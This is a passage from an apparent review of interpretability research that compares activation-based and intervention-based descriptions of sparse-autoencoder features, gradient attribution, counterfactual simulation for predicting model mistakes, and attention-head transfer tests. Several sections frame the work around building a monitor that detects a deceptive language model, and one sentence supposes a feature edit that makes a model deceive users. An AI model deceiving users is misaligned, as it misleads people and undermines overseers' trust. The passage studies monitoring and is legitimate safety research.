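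He and colleagues used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two tests to score the results on two layers in each of three models. They compared the results with labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, including some labels that GPT-5 had written. They also tested Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows their published scores averaged over the six layers.

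| Descriptions | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia labels by GPT-5 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Activation Oracles | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| SAEExplainer | 73.5% | 67.1% |

A stronger model using activation data gained 13 points on the input test but only three on the output test. This is the expected result if activating text contains limited information about a feature's effects and the default labels already capture most of it. SAEExplainer gained eight points on the output test, which seems to show that optimizing for activations can improve an explainer's descriptions of effects.

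However, SAEExplainer's advantage may come from the feature's direction, which it takes as input in addition to learning from activations. Vocabulary projection shows that the direction alone contains a lot of information about effects. Activation Oracles also take the direction as input but did barely better than the default labels on the output test, so access to the direction isn't enough without suitable training. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training an explainer with the same reward but giving it only excerpts.

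### An effect that observation can't determine

Activation data may also fail to reveal a feature's effect if the activations never varied in the direction that an edit moves them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs generally can't determine what such an edit will do.

A network with two activations, x₁ and x₂, is enough to see why. Suppose x₂ happens to equal 3 on every prompt anyone has tried, and consider two possible networks:

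- Network A: output = 2x₁
- Network B: output = 2x₁ + 5(x₂ − 3)

A and B give the same output on every observed prompt because the extra term in B is always zero there. But adding 1 to x₂ leaves A's output unchanged and changes B's by 5. Replacing the 5 with another number can produce any effect, positive or negative, without changing the observations, so the effect isn't identifiable from this evidence.

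This was almost always the case in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, with the same task, answer and length within each group. Eleven points can vary along at most ten directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions per token. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which the group varied.

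That figure depends more on the size of the groups than on language. Activations vary in far more directions when a labelling method uses 10 million tokens, and the researchers note that a small sample can't show how much text varies in general. The theorem applies only to directions in which activations stay constant across all the data. With a large corpus, the more common problem is that a feature varies together with other things.

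A developer who has the model's weights can also tell A from B without making an edit. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, and a computer can work it out from the weights in one backward pass through the network. With respect to x₂ it is 0 in A and 5 in B. Averaged over prompts, the gradient gives an estimate of an edit's effect that Guo and colleagues call its attribution:

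α = E[Δ · ∇F]

Here Δ is the edit, F is the output and ∇F is its gradient. Like vocabulary projection, the estimate does not rely on activation data alone and does not require an intervention. It is accurate for small edits, but a large edit can move the activations to a region where the gradient is different.

### Why a correlation gives the wrong effect

A researcher who has only observations could still try to predict an edit's effect by fitting a straight line. They would plot the output against the feature's activation across many prompts, find the slope, and multiply it by the average size of the edit. Call the result ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that its difference from the gradient estimate always splits into three parts:

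ρ − α = s + c − e

The first part, s, is the Stein residual. It arises when the output follows a curve, because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can then differ from the curve's average slope at those prompts. The second, c, is the omitted-variable term. Other activations usually change when the feature is more active, and the fitted slope includes their effects. The third, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It matters for ablation because removing a feature is a bigger edit on prompts where the feature is more active, and the output may be more sensitive on those prompts.

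Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Observed activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Increase x | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| x₁ and x₂, always equal | x₂ | Increase x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

In the first row, the line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the curve's slope at each point is 3. In the second row, the output depends only on x₂, so changing x₁ alone does nothing. But x₁ and x₂ always move together in the data, so the line can't show which one matters. The deception feature would be like x₁ if it were always active together with a secrecy feature and only the secrecy feature affected the answer.

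In the third row, setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the others, so the average effect is −0.5. The line predicts this exactly, while the gradient estimate is twice the true effect. The line is right because the edit moves the activation from one observed value to another, and the data already include outputs at both values. Observation can therefore predict even a large edit if the resulting activations resemble those the model has on ordinary text and nothing relevant is left out.

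### Gradient and slope predictions in four models

Guo and colleagues compared the two estimates with real interventions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. The prompts covered 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word or adding two numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first for the task barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank and its effect differ in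 this way.

Their broader results were similar. For the features with the steepest fitted slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering edit. These slopes had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The gradient estimate was closer than the slope to the real effect for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This is a weak test of the gradient, because the edits typically changed the answer's probability by well under 0.1%, and a gradient by definition describes the effect of a very small change.

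Larger edits give more information. When the researchers steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest activation, the gradient still had the right sign in 93 to 98% of cases, compared with 50 to 83% for the slope. When they steered by five times that amount, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size for most of the features the observational method had selected.

The researchers also removed features one at a time. Among the removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the slope in 17 to 35%. The slope did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the fitted line uses only a feature's activation at the last token of the prompt. If the feature is active only on earlier tokens, the line predicts no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models,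 the line predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected features even though the gradient estimate was not negligible. Lines fitted to activations averaged over several tokens avoided most of these misses, but they still exaggerated the effects overall.

Gradients also helped to choose features. Among the features that the observational method had already selected, the gradient ranked the one with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for the observational method and one for the slope. The researchers also chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and removed them on others. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by slope in every combination. The observational method compared better with the gradient, and outperformed it on average in Gemma 2 2B.

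These experiments used only familiar kinds of text. The held-out prompts were a random fifth of the same collection, so they shared tasks and templates with the rest. The predictions for single removals also used the gradient on the prompt being tested. A developer can compute that gradient for any prompt they have, but it is a new measurement each time, so the predictions' accuracy doesn't show that a description written in advance would still be right. The experiments show that correlations poorly predict the size of an edit's effect even before the data change, but leave open whether causal descriptions lose less accuracy when the data do change.

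### A direct test on new kinds of text

None of these experiments measures how much worse each type of description scores when the text changes. To test this directly, researchers could write both types for the same features from one kind of text and score them on other kinds.

About 2,000 features chosen at random from one SAE should be enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used roughly that many and had a margin of error of 2.2 points on each score. Comparing two losses involves four scores, so the margin would be about 4.4 points if the scores were independent. It would probably be smaller here because the same features appear in all four. Random selection matters because a set picked for strong steering effects would favour intervention-based descriptions.

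The researchers could write every description from novels and news stories, with the same explainer model. They would need four descriptions of each feature:

- one from excerpts of the novels and news
- one from steering the model on prompts from the same novels and news
- one from vocabulary projection
- one from excerpts of several other kinds of text as well, with the same total number of excerpts.

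The last of these is a fair test of the view that varied observation is enough, provided that the test texts are of kinds not used to produce any of the descriptions. The methods should also use similar amounts of text. TokenChange currently uses about 1,000 tokens per feature, while activation-based labelling searches through millions, so a difference in robustness could simply reflect the amount of text used.

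The new text should cover the three ways data can change. A different mix of novels and news would change only the proportions. Logs from software agents would add a new kind of input. Honest stories about lying, used alongside undramatic deceptive transcripts, could change the relationship between a cue and a concept. Guo and colleagues left paraphrased templates for four of their tasks out of their collection, and these would make a convenient mild shift.

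Each description would then take both the input test and the output test, on the old text and on each new kind. The passages and steering prompts should come from the text in question, because sentences that a language model invents from a description may resemble the old text. For either test, let A be the score of the activation-based descriptions and I the score of the intervention-based ones. The main result would be

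D = (A_old − A_new) − (I_old − I_new)

If A falls from 49% to 40% and I falls from 55% to 52%, then D = 9 − 3 = 6 points, so the activation-based descriptions have lost more. The scores on new text matter as well as the losses, because a description that starts at 36% on the output test would look robust when it can hardly get worse, since guessing gives 33%.

Several controls would help to interpret a fall in scores on new text. If descriptions written from the new text also score badly, the new text is probably just harder to judge, but if they score well, the old descriptions don't hold on the new text. Shuffling descriptions among features, as Paulo and colleagues did to check their intervention score, would show how well a judge can do by guessing from the style of the text. Researchers should also set the strength of steering, as Paulo and colleagues do, so that it disturbs the output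 equally on every kind of text.

If D were well above zero on the output test across all three kinds of change, that would support the claim that causal evidence is more robust. It would also be enough for a developer who wants to steer the model. Someone building a deception monitor needs to know what turns the feature on, so D would have to be positive on the input test too, and the intervention-based descriptions would have to score well on that test with the new text. If the labels written from varied text lost no more than the intervention-based descriptions, that would support the view that observed patterns predict just as well. Joshi and colleagues' position would gain support if the losses differed between features and researchers had used the contexts in which they tested each feature to predict which descriptions would fail.

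Vocabulary projection would help explain a positive result. It uses no text, so the choice of novels and news can't bias it. If its descriptions were as accurate on new data as those from steering, the benefit would come from describing a feature by its effects, and researchers could get that benefit from the weights without intervening.

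## Do causal features predict behaviour better on changed inputs?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest experimental support for the causal position in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They first located activations that cause a language model to answer familiar prompts correctly. They then altered the prompts and used those activations to predict which answers would be wrong. On average, their best method was more accurate than using the model's confidence or a probe on activations chosen without regard to their causal role.

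The study's features are subspaces that the researchers find by intervening on the model, not neurons or SAE features, and nobody writes descriptions of them. The study therefore tests whether causal evidence helps on new inputs, which is part of what supporters of intervention-based descriptions need to show.

### Finding a causal variable in the activations

One of the tasks asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $8.50." The researchers start from a high-level model, a short account of the steps that would solve the task:

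- lower check: is the price above the lower limit?
- upper check: is the price below the upper limit?
- answer: "yes" if both checks are true, otherwise "no"

The two checks are causal variables because their values determine the answer. The currency symbol is not part of this causal model because it shouldn't affect the answer. Earlier research on another language model had proposed and tested the same causal model.

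The researchers use an interchange intervention, a form of patching that involves two prompts, to test whether a network computes the lower check. Suppose the base prompt asks whether a $7 item costs between $10 and $15. The price passes the upper check but fails the lower one, so the answer is "no". The source prompt is the $8.50 question, where both checks are true. If the base prompt's lower check were replaced with the source's, both checks would be true and the high-level model would answer "yes". If patching some part of the source's activations into the base run also changes the network's answer to "yes", that part seems to carry the result of the lower check.

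Nobody knows in advance which part to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples. Let r be the list of activations at one token and layer, and let Q be a matrix whose rows are directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The patched activations are

r_new = r_base + QᵀQ(r_source − r_base)

The patch replaces the base's value along the directions in Q with the source's value and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. For example, with two activations and a single direction (0.6, 0.8), a base of (5, 0) has the value 3 along that direction and a source of (0, 10) has the value 8. The difference is 5, so the patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, giving (8, 4). The result has the source's value of 8 along the direction and keeps the base's value at right angles to it. The method is called distributed because the directions can mix any number of neurons.

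DAS adjusts Q to minimise the average of

−log P(answer the high-level model predicts | patched activations)

over many pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, drawn from prompts the model had answered correctly. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the predicted answer. An IIA of 1 means that the network always responds to the patch as the high-level model would.

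For the price task, the researchers used one direction for each check, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12. Other variables took up many more dimensions. In a task about which country a city is in, the researchers patched 1,024 dimensions, a quarter of the activations at the patched token.

### Using the checks to predict a mistake

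Suppose that a new prompt has lira signs instead of dollar signs and the model answers "yes". Counterfactual simulation, the study's more successful method, tests whether that answer agrees with the model's own internal checks:

1. Work out what the checks must have been if the model used its usual mechanism. An answer of "yes" means that both were true.
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly and that failed only the lower check, such as the $7 item. Patch in the lower check from the lira prompt. If that check is true, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".
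3. Do the same for the upper check, using a familiar prompt in which the item was too expensive.
4. Repeat with more familiar prompts, and record how often the patched model gives the expected answer.

If the model had answered "no", the item could be too cheap or too expensive, but not both, because the upper limit is always above the lower one. The researchers patch each check in turn into familiar prompts whose answer is "yes", and see whether either patch changes the answer to "no". They noticed that the model may answer "no" as soon as the lower check fails, without using the upper check.

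With k familiar prompts, the score is

score = (number of patched runs that give the expected answer) / k

and a high score predicts that the model's original answer was right. Suppose that the item in the lira prompt was in fact too cheap and that the model's lower check correctly came out false, but the strange symbol led it to say "yes" anyway. Patching that false check into the prompt about the $7 item leaves the answer at "no". The expected "yes" never appears, the score is low, and the method correctly predicts a mistake.

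This procedure uses the model's answer to the new prompt, not the correct answer, so it is better at finding mistakes that arise after the checks than mistakes in the checks themselves. If the model wrongly computed "true" for the lower check and answered accordingly, the patches could all work, giving a high score. The procedure may still catch some of these cases, because a model that makes a mistake about the price may also represent the check less clearly, which would make the patches work less often.

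Value probing is cheaper. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar, correctly answered prompts to read the value of a causal variable from its subspace. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value:

score = max over v of P(variable = v | activations)

If the classifier gives the lower check a 98% chance of being true, value probing predicts a correct answer. If the chance is 55%, it predicts a mistake, because the model does not seem to represent clearly whether the price is above the limit. The classifier needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model seldom makes mistakes. However, value probing does not compare the check with the model's answer, so it would miss the error in the lira example if the classifier gave the false check a very low chance of being true.

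Simulation takes far more compute than value probing because the model has to generate an answer for every patched prompt. The researchers generated up to 98 tokens for each price question, so testing one check on ten familiar prompts takes up to 980 passes through the network. Value probing can stop partway through a single pass.

### Five tasks and ten changes

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, on five tasks. For each task, the researchers fitted their methods on familiar prompts and tested them on two kinds of altered prompts.

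| Task | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is in a range | Lira signs instead of dollar signs | Typing errors |
| Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Chinese names | Rephrased question |
| Name the country a city is in | Field names in another language | Both cities in the examples are in the same country |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | Extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
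| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books | Rephrased question |

The researchers looked for changes that made the model less accurate. Accuracy fell by anywhere from one percentage point for the longer Harry Potter passages to 27 for the rephrased name question. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The researchers measured each method by AUC-ROC, averaged over three random splits of the data.

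The rival methods were confidence scores and probes. The four confidence scores average the log-probabilities of tokens in the model's answer, but differ in which tokens they include and how they rescale the probabilities. The rival probes were trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using either the activations at the last token of the prompt or background features that play no causal role in the task. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe at the causal site, where they had located the causal variable.

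The table gives three of the ten results and the overall averages. The confidence scores are from the version with the best average.

| Change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal site | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| New option labels | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
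| Average of all ten | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. It lost narrowly when the multiple-choice options had new labels, and by more on the longer Harry Potter passages, where it scored 0.860 against 0.931 for one of the confidence scores. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods. That figure is in percentage points, from 0.723 to 0.862, which is a relative improvement of about 19% over the best earlier method.

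A stricter comparison uses the best of the six other methods for each change, which can only be chosen once the results are known. Simulation still beats their average of 0.798 by six points, but a few of its individual leads are uncertain. On price questions with typing errors, simulation scored 0.875 and the last-token probe 0.840, a gap smaller than the 0.05 by which simulation's score varied between splits.

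Simulation scored higher when the researchers wrote rules for extracting the answer from the model's text, such as finding the "yes" or "no" in a long reply about prices. It averaged 0.862 with these rules and 0.810 when it used token probabilities instead. The token-probability version scored only 0.624 with lira signs, slightly below ordinary confidence. Value probing averaged 0.745, only a little above the best confidence score.

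On familiar prompts, the last-token probe averaged 0.883 over the five tasks, close to simulation's 0.904, but the gap grew to 15 points after the prompts changed. A developer who tested only the familiar prompts would have had little reason to choose simulation, which needs more computation.

In a further experiment, the advantage depended on the size of the change. For the city task, the researchers gave the model two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another country. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model named the right country 89% of the time, almost as often as usual. When they came from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72%.

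| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Simulation did no better than confidence in the mildest case and 19 points better in the most severe. This fits the theory of invariant prediction, in which causal predictors help mainly when the data change a lot. The result may also show why simulation works. If the model outputs "Suriname" only because it appeared in both examples, it could be quite confident, but the activations at the city's name may still represent the correct country. Patching them into a familiar prompt would then produce that country, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake.

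### How much of the gain comes from the feature

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both location and method, so comparing probes of the same kind at different locations is a better test of whether causal features are more robust. Averaged over the ten input changes, the probe scored 0.714 at the last token and 0.781 at the causal site, while simulation scored 0.862. About 0.07 of the improvement therefore came from the choice of feature and 0.08 from the method.

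The average combines tasks in which the causal variable is at different positions. For the price, name and city tasks, it is at a word inside the prompt, such as the price or the city. For multiple-choice questions and Harry Potter passages, the researchers located it at the last token, the same token the rival probe uses.

| Changes | Probe at last token | Probe at causal site | Counterfactual simulation |
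|---|---|---|---|
| Six changes to the price, name and city tasks | 0.697 | 0.809 | 0.902 |
| Four changes to the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.802 |

The causal site does better on all six changes where the sites differ, by an average of 11 points. For the four changes in the second row, the sites are the same and so are the scores, so these changes provide almost no evidence about whether causal features are more robust.

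The six changes also allow a comparison of how much each probe's score drops, like the comparison proposed for descriptions of SAE features. Averaged over the three tasks, the last-token probe's score fell by 0.19, from 0.891 on familiar prompts to 0.697 on changed ones, while the score of the probe at the causal site fell by 0.11, from 0.921 to 0.809. In the price and city tasks, the two probes scored the same on familiar prompts, so a better starting score can't explain their later difference.

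Some of the difference may come from how the prompts end rather than from causation. In the published list of prompts, the familiar version of the name task ends with an opening quotation mark, while both altered versions end with "Answer:". A probe trained on activations at a quotation mark could easily fail at a colon, regardless of what the model encodes about the names. The name task has the two largest gaps of the six, at 20 and 22 points, and the last-token probe scores 0.444 on the rephrased question, which is worse than guessing. One illustration in the paper shows the Chinese names with the original ending, so this explanation may not apply to both altered versions. Without the name task, the causal site's average advantage falls from 11 points to six.

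The probe on background features, a second control, averaged 0.684 over the ten changes, ten points below the probe at the causal site. But it did better on the rephrased name question, with 0.749 compared with 0.665, and was very slightly ahead on two other changes. So a probe at a causal site predicts behaviour better on average, but features without a causal role can still predict it well.

The researchers also didn't choose the sites by causal effect alone. For each task, their list of settings gives several layers around the one with the highest AUC-ROC. They made these choices using familiar data, so the altered prompts did not influence them. But the sites that did well were both causal and already known to predict correctness. A cleaner experiment would match each causal site with a non-causal one at a similar position that predicts equally well on familiar prompts, then compare the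 two on new prompts.

The probe at the causal site only observes activations. The researchers needed interventions to find the site, but an ordinary classifier kept more of its accuracy there. This result is easier to apply than simulation because a developer could intervene once to choose where to place a monitor, then run it with little compute.

### When the same mechanism gives the right answer

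In a poster about the study, Huang and colleagues reason that a model that succeeds at a task on familiar prompts probably has a systematic method for solving it, so if it uses the same method on a new prompt, it will probably get that one right too.

The second step depends on the task's rule staying the same. The researchers ensured this by altering only parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, and they define a change as out-of-distribution by its effect on how the model solves the task. If a new prompt asked whether the price was *outside* the range, a model that ran its usual checks and said "yes" when both were true would be wrong every time, yet counterfactual simulation would give those answers high scores. A rule can also change less visibly, for instance if users in a new setting mean something different by the same question.

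The method also works only if a model tends to be wrong when it uses a different mechanism. A model could answer some price questions correctly in another way, perhaps by comparing the numbers in its written reply, and the method would give those answers low scores. The high AUC-ROC figures suggest that this didn't happen often in these tasks, but models that write out long chains of reasoning have more opportunity to reach correct answers in other ways.

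All the tasks had a known structure, with high-level models supplied by earlier research, and the method did best where those models were most complete. On familiar multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew only how the network selects an option and not how it works out algebra or international law, simulation scored 0.785 and confidence 0.810. This is expected, because the method finds mistakes that occur after the causal variable is computed. If the network wrongly identifies the second option as correct, it will still represent "second option" clearly, and patching that representation into another question will make it choose the second option there.

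Knowing the structure can also make the prediction unnecessary. A few lines of code would check the price answers without looking inside the model, and a list of cities and countries would do the same for the city task. Huang and colleagues suggest more useful applications, such as deciding which questions in a new benchmark need a human to check the answers, or verifying references to source data in medical records. They also think that automatic interpretability could reduce the need for prior knowledge. A description of a feature would supply a simple high-level model,

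input → concept → output

which researchers could verify by interchange interventions and then use for counterfactual simulation. That would connect their method to the written descriptions of SAE features, but the experiments don't include it.

In the name and city tasks, subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes on altered prompts poorly. The researchers think the likely reason is that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model that can't name a city's country may still have read the city's name correctly, and changing the name would change its answer.

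To predict an outcome, a feature has to vary with it as well as affect it. A car needs a charged battery to start, but checking the batteries in a fleet won't help predict breakdowns if every battery is fully charged. Huang and colleagues recommend using IIA and AUC-ROC together. If two subspaces control a variable equally well, they recommend choosing the one that better predicts mistakes.

The study's success also doesn't contradict the finding, first reported by Kaufmann, Li and colleagues in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), that observation alone can predict how models treat new bracket strings. The aim of the bracket experiments was to identify which of many small models had learned a rule, while Huang and colleagues tried to identify which of a single model's answers were wrong. A feature could help with one of these tasks but not the other.

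The deception monitor differs from Huang and colleagues' work mainly in what it has to predict. They predicted whether an answer was correct, and could label thousands of answers automatically. A model can give a deceptive answer even when it has computed the correct one. Patching could show that the answer disagrees with what the model represents internally, which would be valuable evidence, but the same disagreement occurs when a strange currency symbol confuses an honest model. To detect deception, researchers would need a high-level model that includes an intention to mislead as a variable, and enough confirmed examples to find that variable. They would need to test separately whether causal sites improve probes for deception and misuse.

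The results on altered prompts also come from only one model. On familiar prompts in the city task, simulation scored 0.892 with the base Llama 3 8B and 0.877 with Llama 2 13B Chat. The researchers left simulation out of their tests on Llama 3 70B because of the computation it required. Stanford AIMS's *OOD-Prediction* contains 142,805 of the study's prompts, with labels for whether the model answered correctly, which should make it easier to try other predictors on the same mistakes. To test newer models, researchers would have to run the prompts and locate the causal variables again.

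### Harder problems with unknown mechanisms

Some later projects use internal mechanisms to judge reliability without a complete account of the task. *Inside-Out* (2026) does this for vision transformers, networks that process images. It extracts a circuit, meaning the causal interactions between a network's internal representations, and derives two measures of how well the network will generalise, one for choosing between models before deployment and one for monitoring a model's performance as its inputs change. Neither needs labelled images from the new setting, so they could be useful where a developer can't confirm which outputs are wrong.

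*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on a harder version of the problem that Huang and colleagues studied. Teams are invited to predict whether a language model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve variations of it. The models come from entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. The paper cites Huang and colleagues' work as having a similar aim.

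The organisers turn each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer. In one problem, the model has to find the length of a segment inside a triangle from the triangle's three side lengths. Changing the side lengths produces a new problem with a known answer, as long as the new lengths satisfy the stated constraints. A model's solution counts as fragile if it fails on most of the variations under a given type of change, and the organisers leave out unclear cases. The teams' programs receive a problem, a model and a type of change, and have to predict whether the model's solution is robust or fragile.

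The design includes 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. Thirty problems are for the final test, which gives about 240 combinations of problem and model. If these were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points. The real margin is probably larger, because combinations that share a problem or a model are likely to have similar outcomes.

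In the organisers' first trials, on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, a probe at the last token reached 58.4% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties are 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively, so the ranking could easily change. As in the study by Huang and colleagues, though, a last-token probe is a weak baseline, and a causal method would also have to beat the confidence classifier.

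Huang and colleagues had the advantage of a verified high-level model, but no one has such a model of how the systems in this competition solve olympiad problems. The competition does keep their other advantage, an unchanged method of solution, because the variations follow the same template. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

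A high score in the competition would not by itself support the causal position, because teams may use any signal, including token probabilities and the model's outputs. They may also be able to do well by learning which models are generally reliable, since every type of model in the final test also appears in the public validation data. The website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* describes an earlier version in which the labels belonged to whole models, one "robust" and one "spurious". The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change, which should show whether a method can tell one model's robust solutions from its fragile ones. If a causal method could do this on changes it had not seen in training, that would be stronger evidence for the causal position than results from the price and name tasks, where the researchers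 knew what to look for.

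## Does a measured effect stay the same on other prompts?

An intervention-based description is useful on new data only if the effect it reports also occurs there. When an experimenter replaces every activation in a layer, the network's fixed weights guarantee that it will. Steering and ablation change only part of a layer, and the prompt determines the rest, so the same edit can have different effects on different prompts. Researchers have measured how much the effects differ for attention heads, larger circuits and steering directions.

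### Moving an operation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts asked for simple computations with numbers, digits, dates and clock times. For a head that seems to help with clock times, the four tests are:

1. Necessity: set the head's output to zero and check that the model gets worse at clock times but not at other prompts.
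2. Readability: use a simple classifier to tell from the head's output which computation the prompt asks for.
3. Repair: remove the head's output, put it back on the same prompt, and measure how much of the damage this undoes.
4. Transfer: copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for addition into one that asks for subtraction, and see whether the model adds.

In Qwen, zeroing the five heads most important for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its original value. On every other kind of prompt, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's output at the words of the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it at the answer repaired 6%. The head therefore matters while the model reads the question, which makes it a good candidate for a component that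 signals which operation to perform.

Suppose the source prompt asks for the time three hours after 2:00 and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before 2:00. If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output into the target should make "5:00" more likely. On prompts of this kind, copying the output raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4.

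As a control, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The source's answer rose by 1.338, more than the 1.209 measured when the operations differed. Impossible answers in the right format also became more likely. The head seems to carry something about the prompt in general. Without the control, the earlier rise would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

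Heads in the other models passed the repair test even more convincingly, but copying their outputs did almost nothing or lowered the source's answer.

| Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

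The full transfer test covers roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. It uses 25 prompts for each kind of computation, and its error estimates are incomplete. It also tests only selected attention heads, although a model may spread an operation over many parts. In the earlier study of in-context learning, patching one position never transferred the task, but patching nearly all of them did.

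Quirke also tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separates addition from subtraction inside problems such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily identify the operation, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials of switching addition to subtraction and 32 of the reverse. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is below about 11% for each switch. In one of the two sets of trials, the edit hardly affected the output at all, so its failure there is weaker evidence.

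### States that do transfer

Some internal states carry a task from one prompt to another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) extracted such states from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the resulting "function vector" to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. The vector does more than raise the scores of a few related words, so they describe it as a reference to a function. Its effect depends on where they add it and is almost zero in late layers.

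Quirke used a function vector to check that the transfer method could detect a state known to be transferable. In Qwen, adding the vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. Adding it to a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task never worked. The clock-time experiment was like this harder case, because its target prompt already asked for subtraction.

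A second check used three tiny networks trained to add and subtract. One of them stored the choice of operation compactly, and an edit to it could override the prompt, raising the rate of switching from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best control edit of the same size. The other two networks didn't store the choice compactly. No check showed that the method would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a full-sized model when the prompt asks for a different one. The failures with clock times, digits and dates are therefore good evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee transfer, but weaker evidence that these models contain no transferable instruction.

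A description such as "makes the model perform task T" may hold only for prompts that don't already specify the task. For example, suppose a researcher finds that editing a feature makes a model deceive users when its instructions don't mention honesty. The same edit might have little effect when the system prompt requires honest answers.

### Circuits and variants of one task

To find the circuit behind a task, meaning the connected parts of the network that perform it, researchers normally use one set of prompts and look for one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another.

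To measure how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, they keep the circuit running normally and give everything outside it activations from a contrasting prompt. They then compare the logits of the right answer and the contrasting prompt's answer. If m is the average difference between the two, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where "full" is the untouched model and "empty" is the model with every part replaced. Suppose that the right answer leads by 8 in the full model and trails by 2 in the empty one. A circuit that gives it a lead of 7.3 has a faithfulness of 9.3/10 = 0.93, and one that gives it a lead of 0.7 has a faithfulness of 2.7/10 = 0.27.

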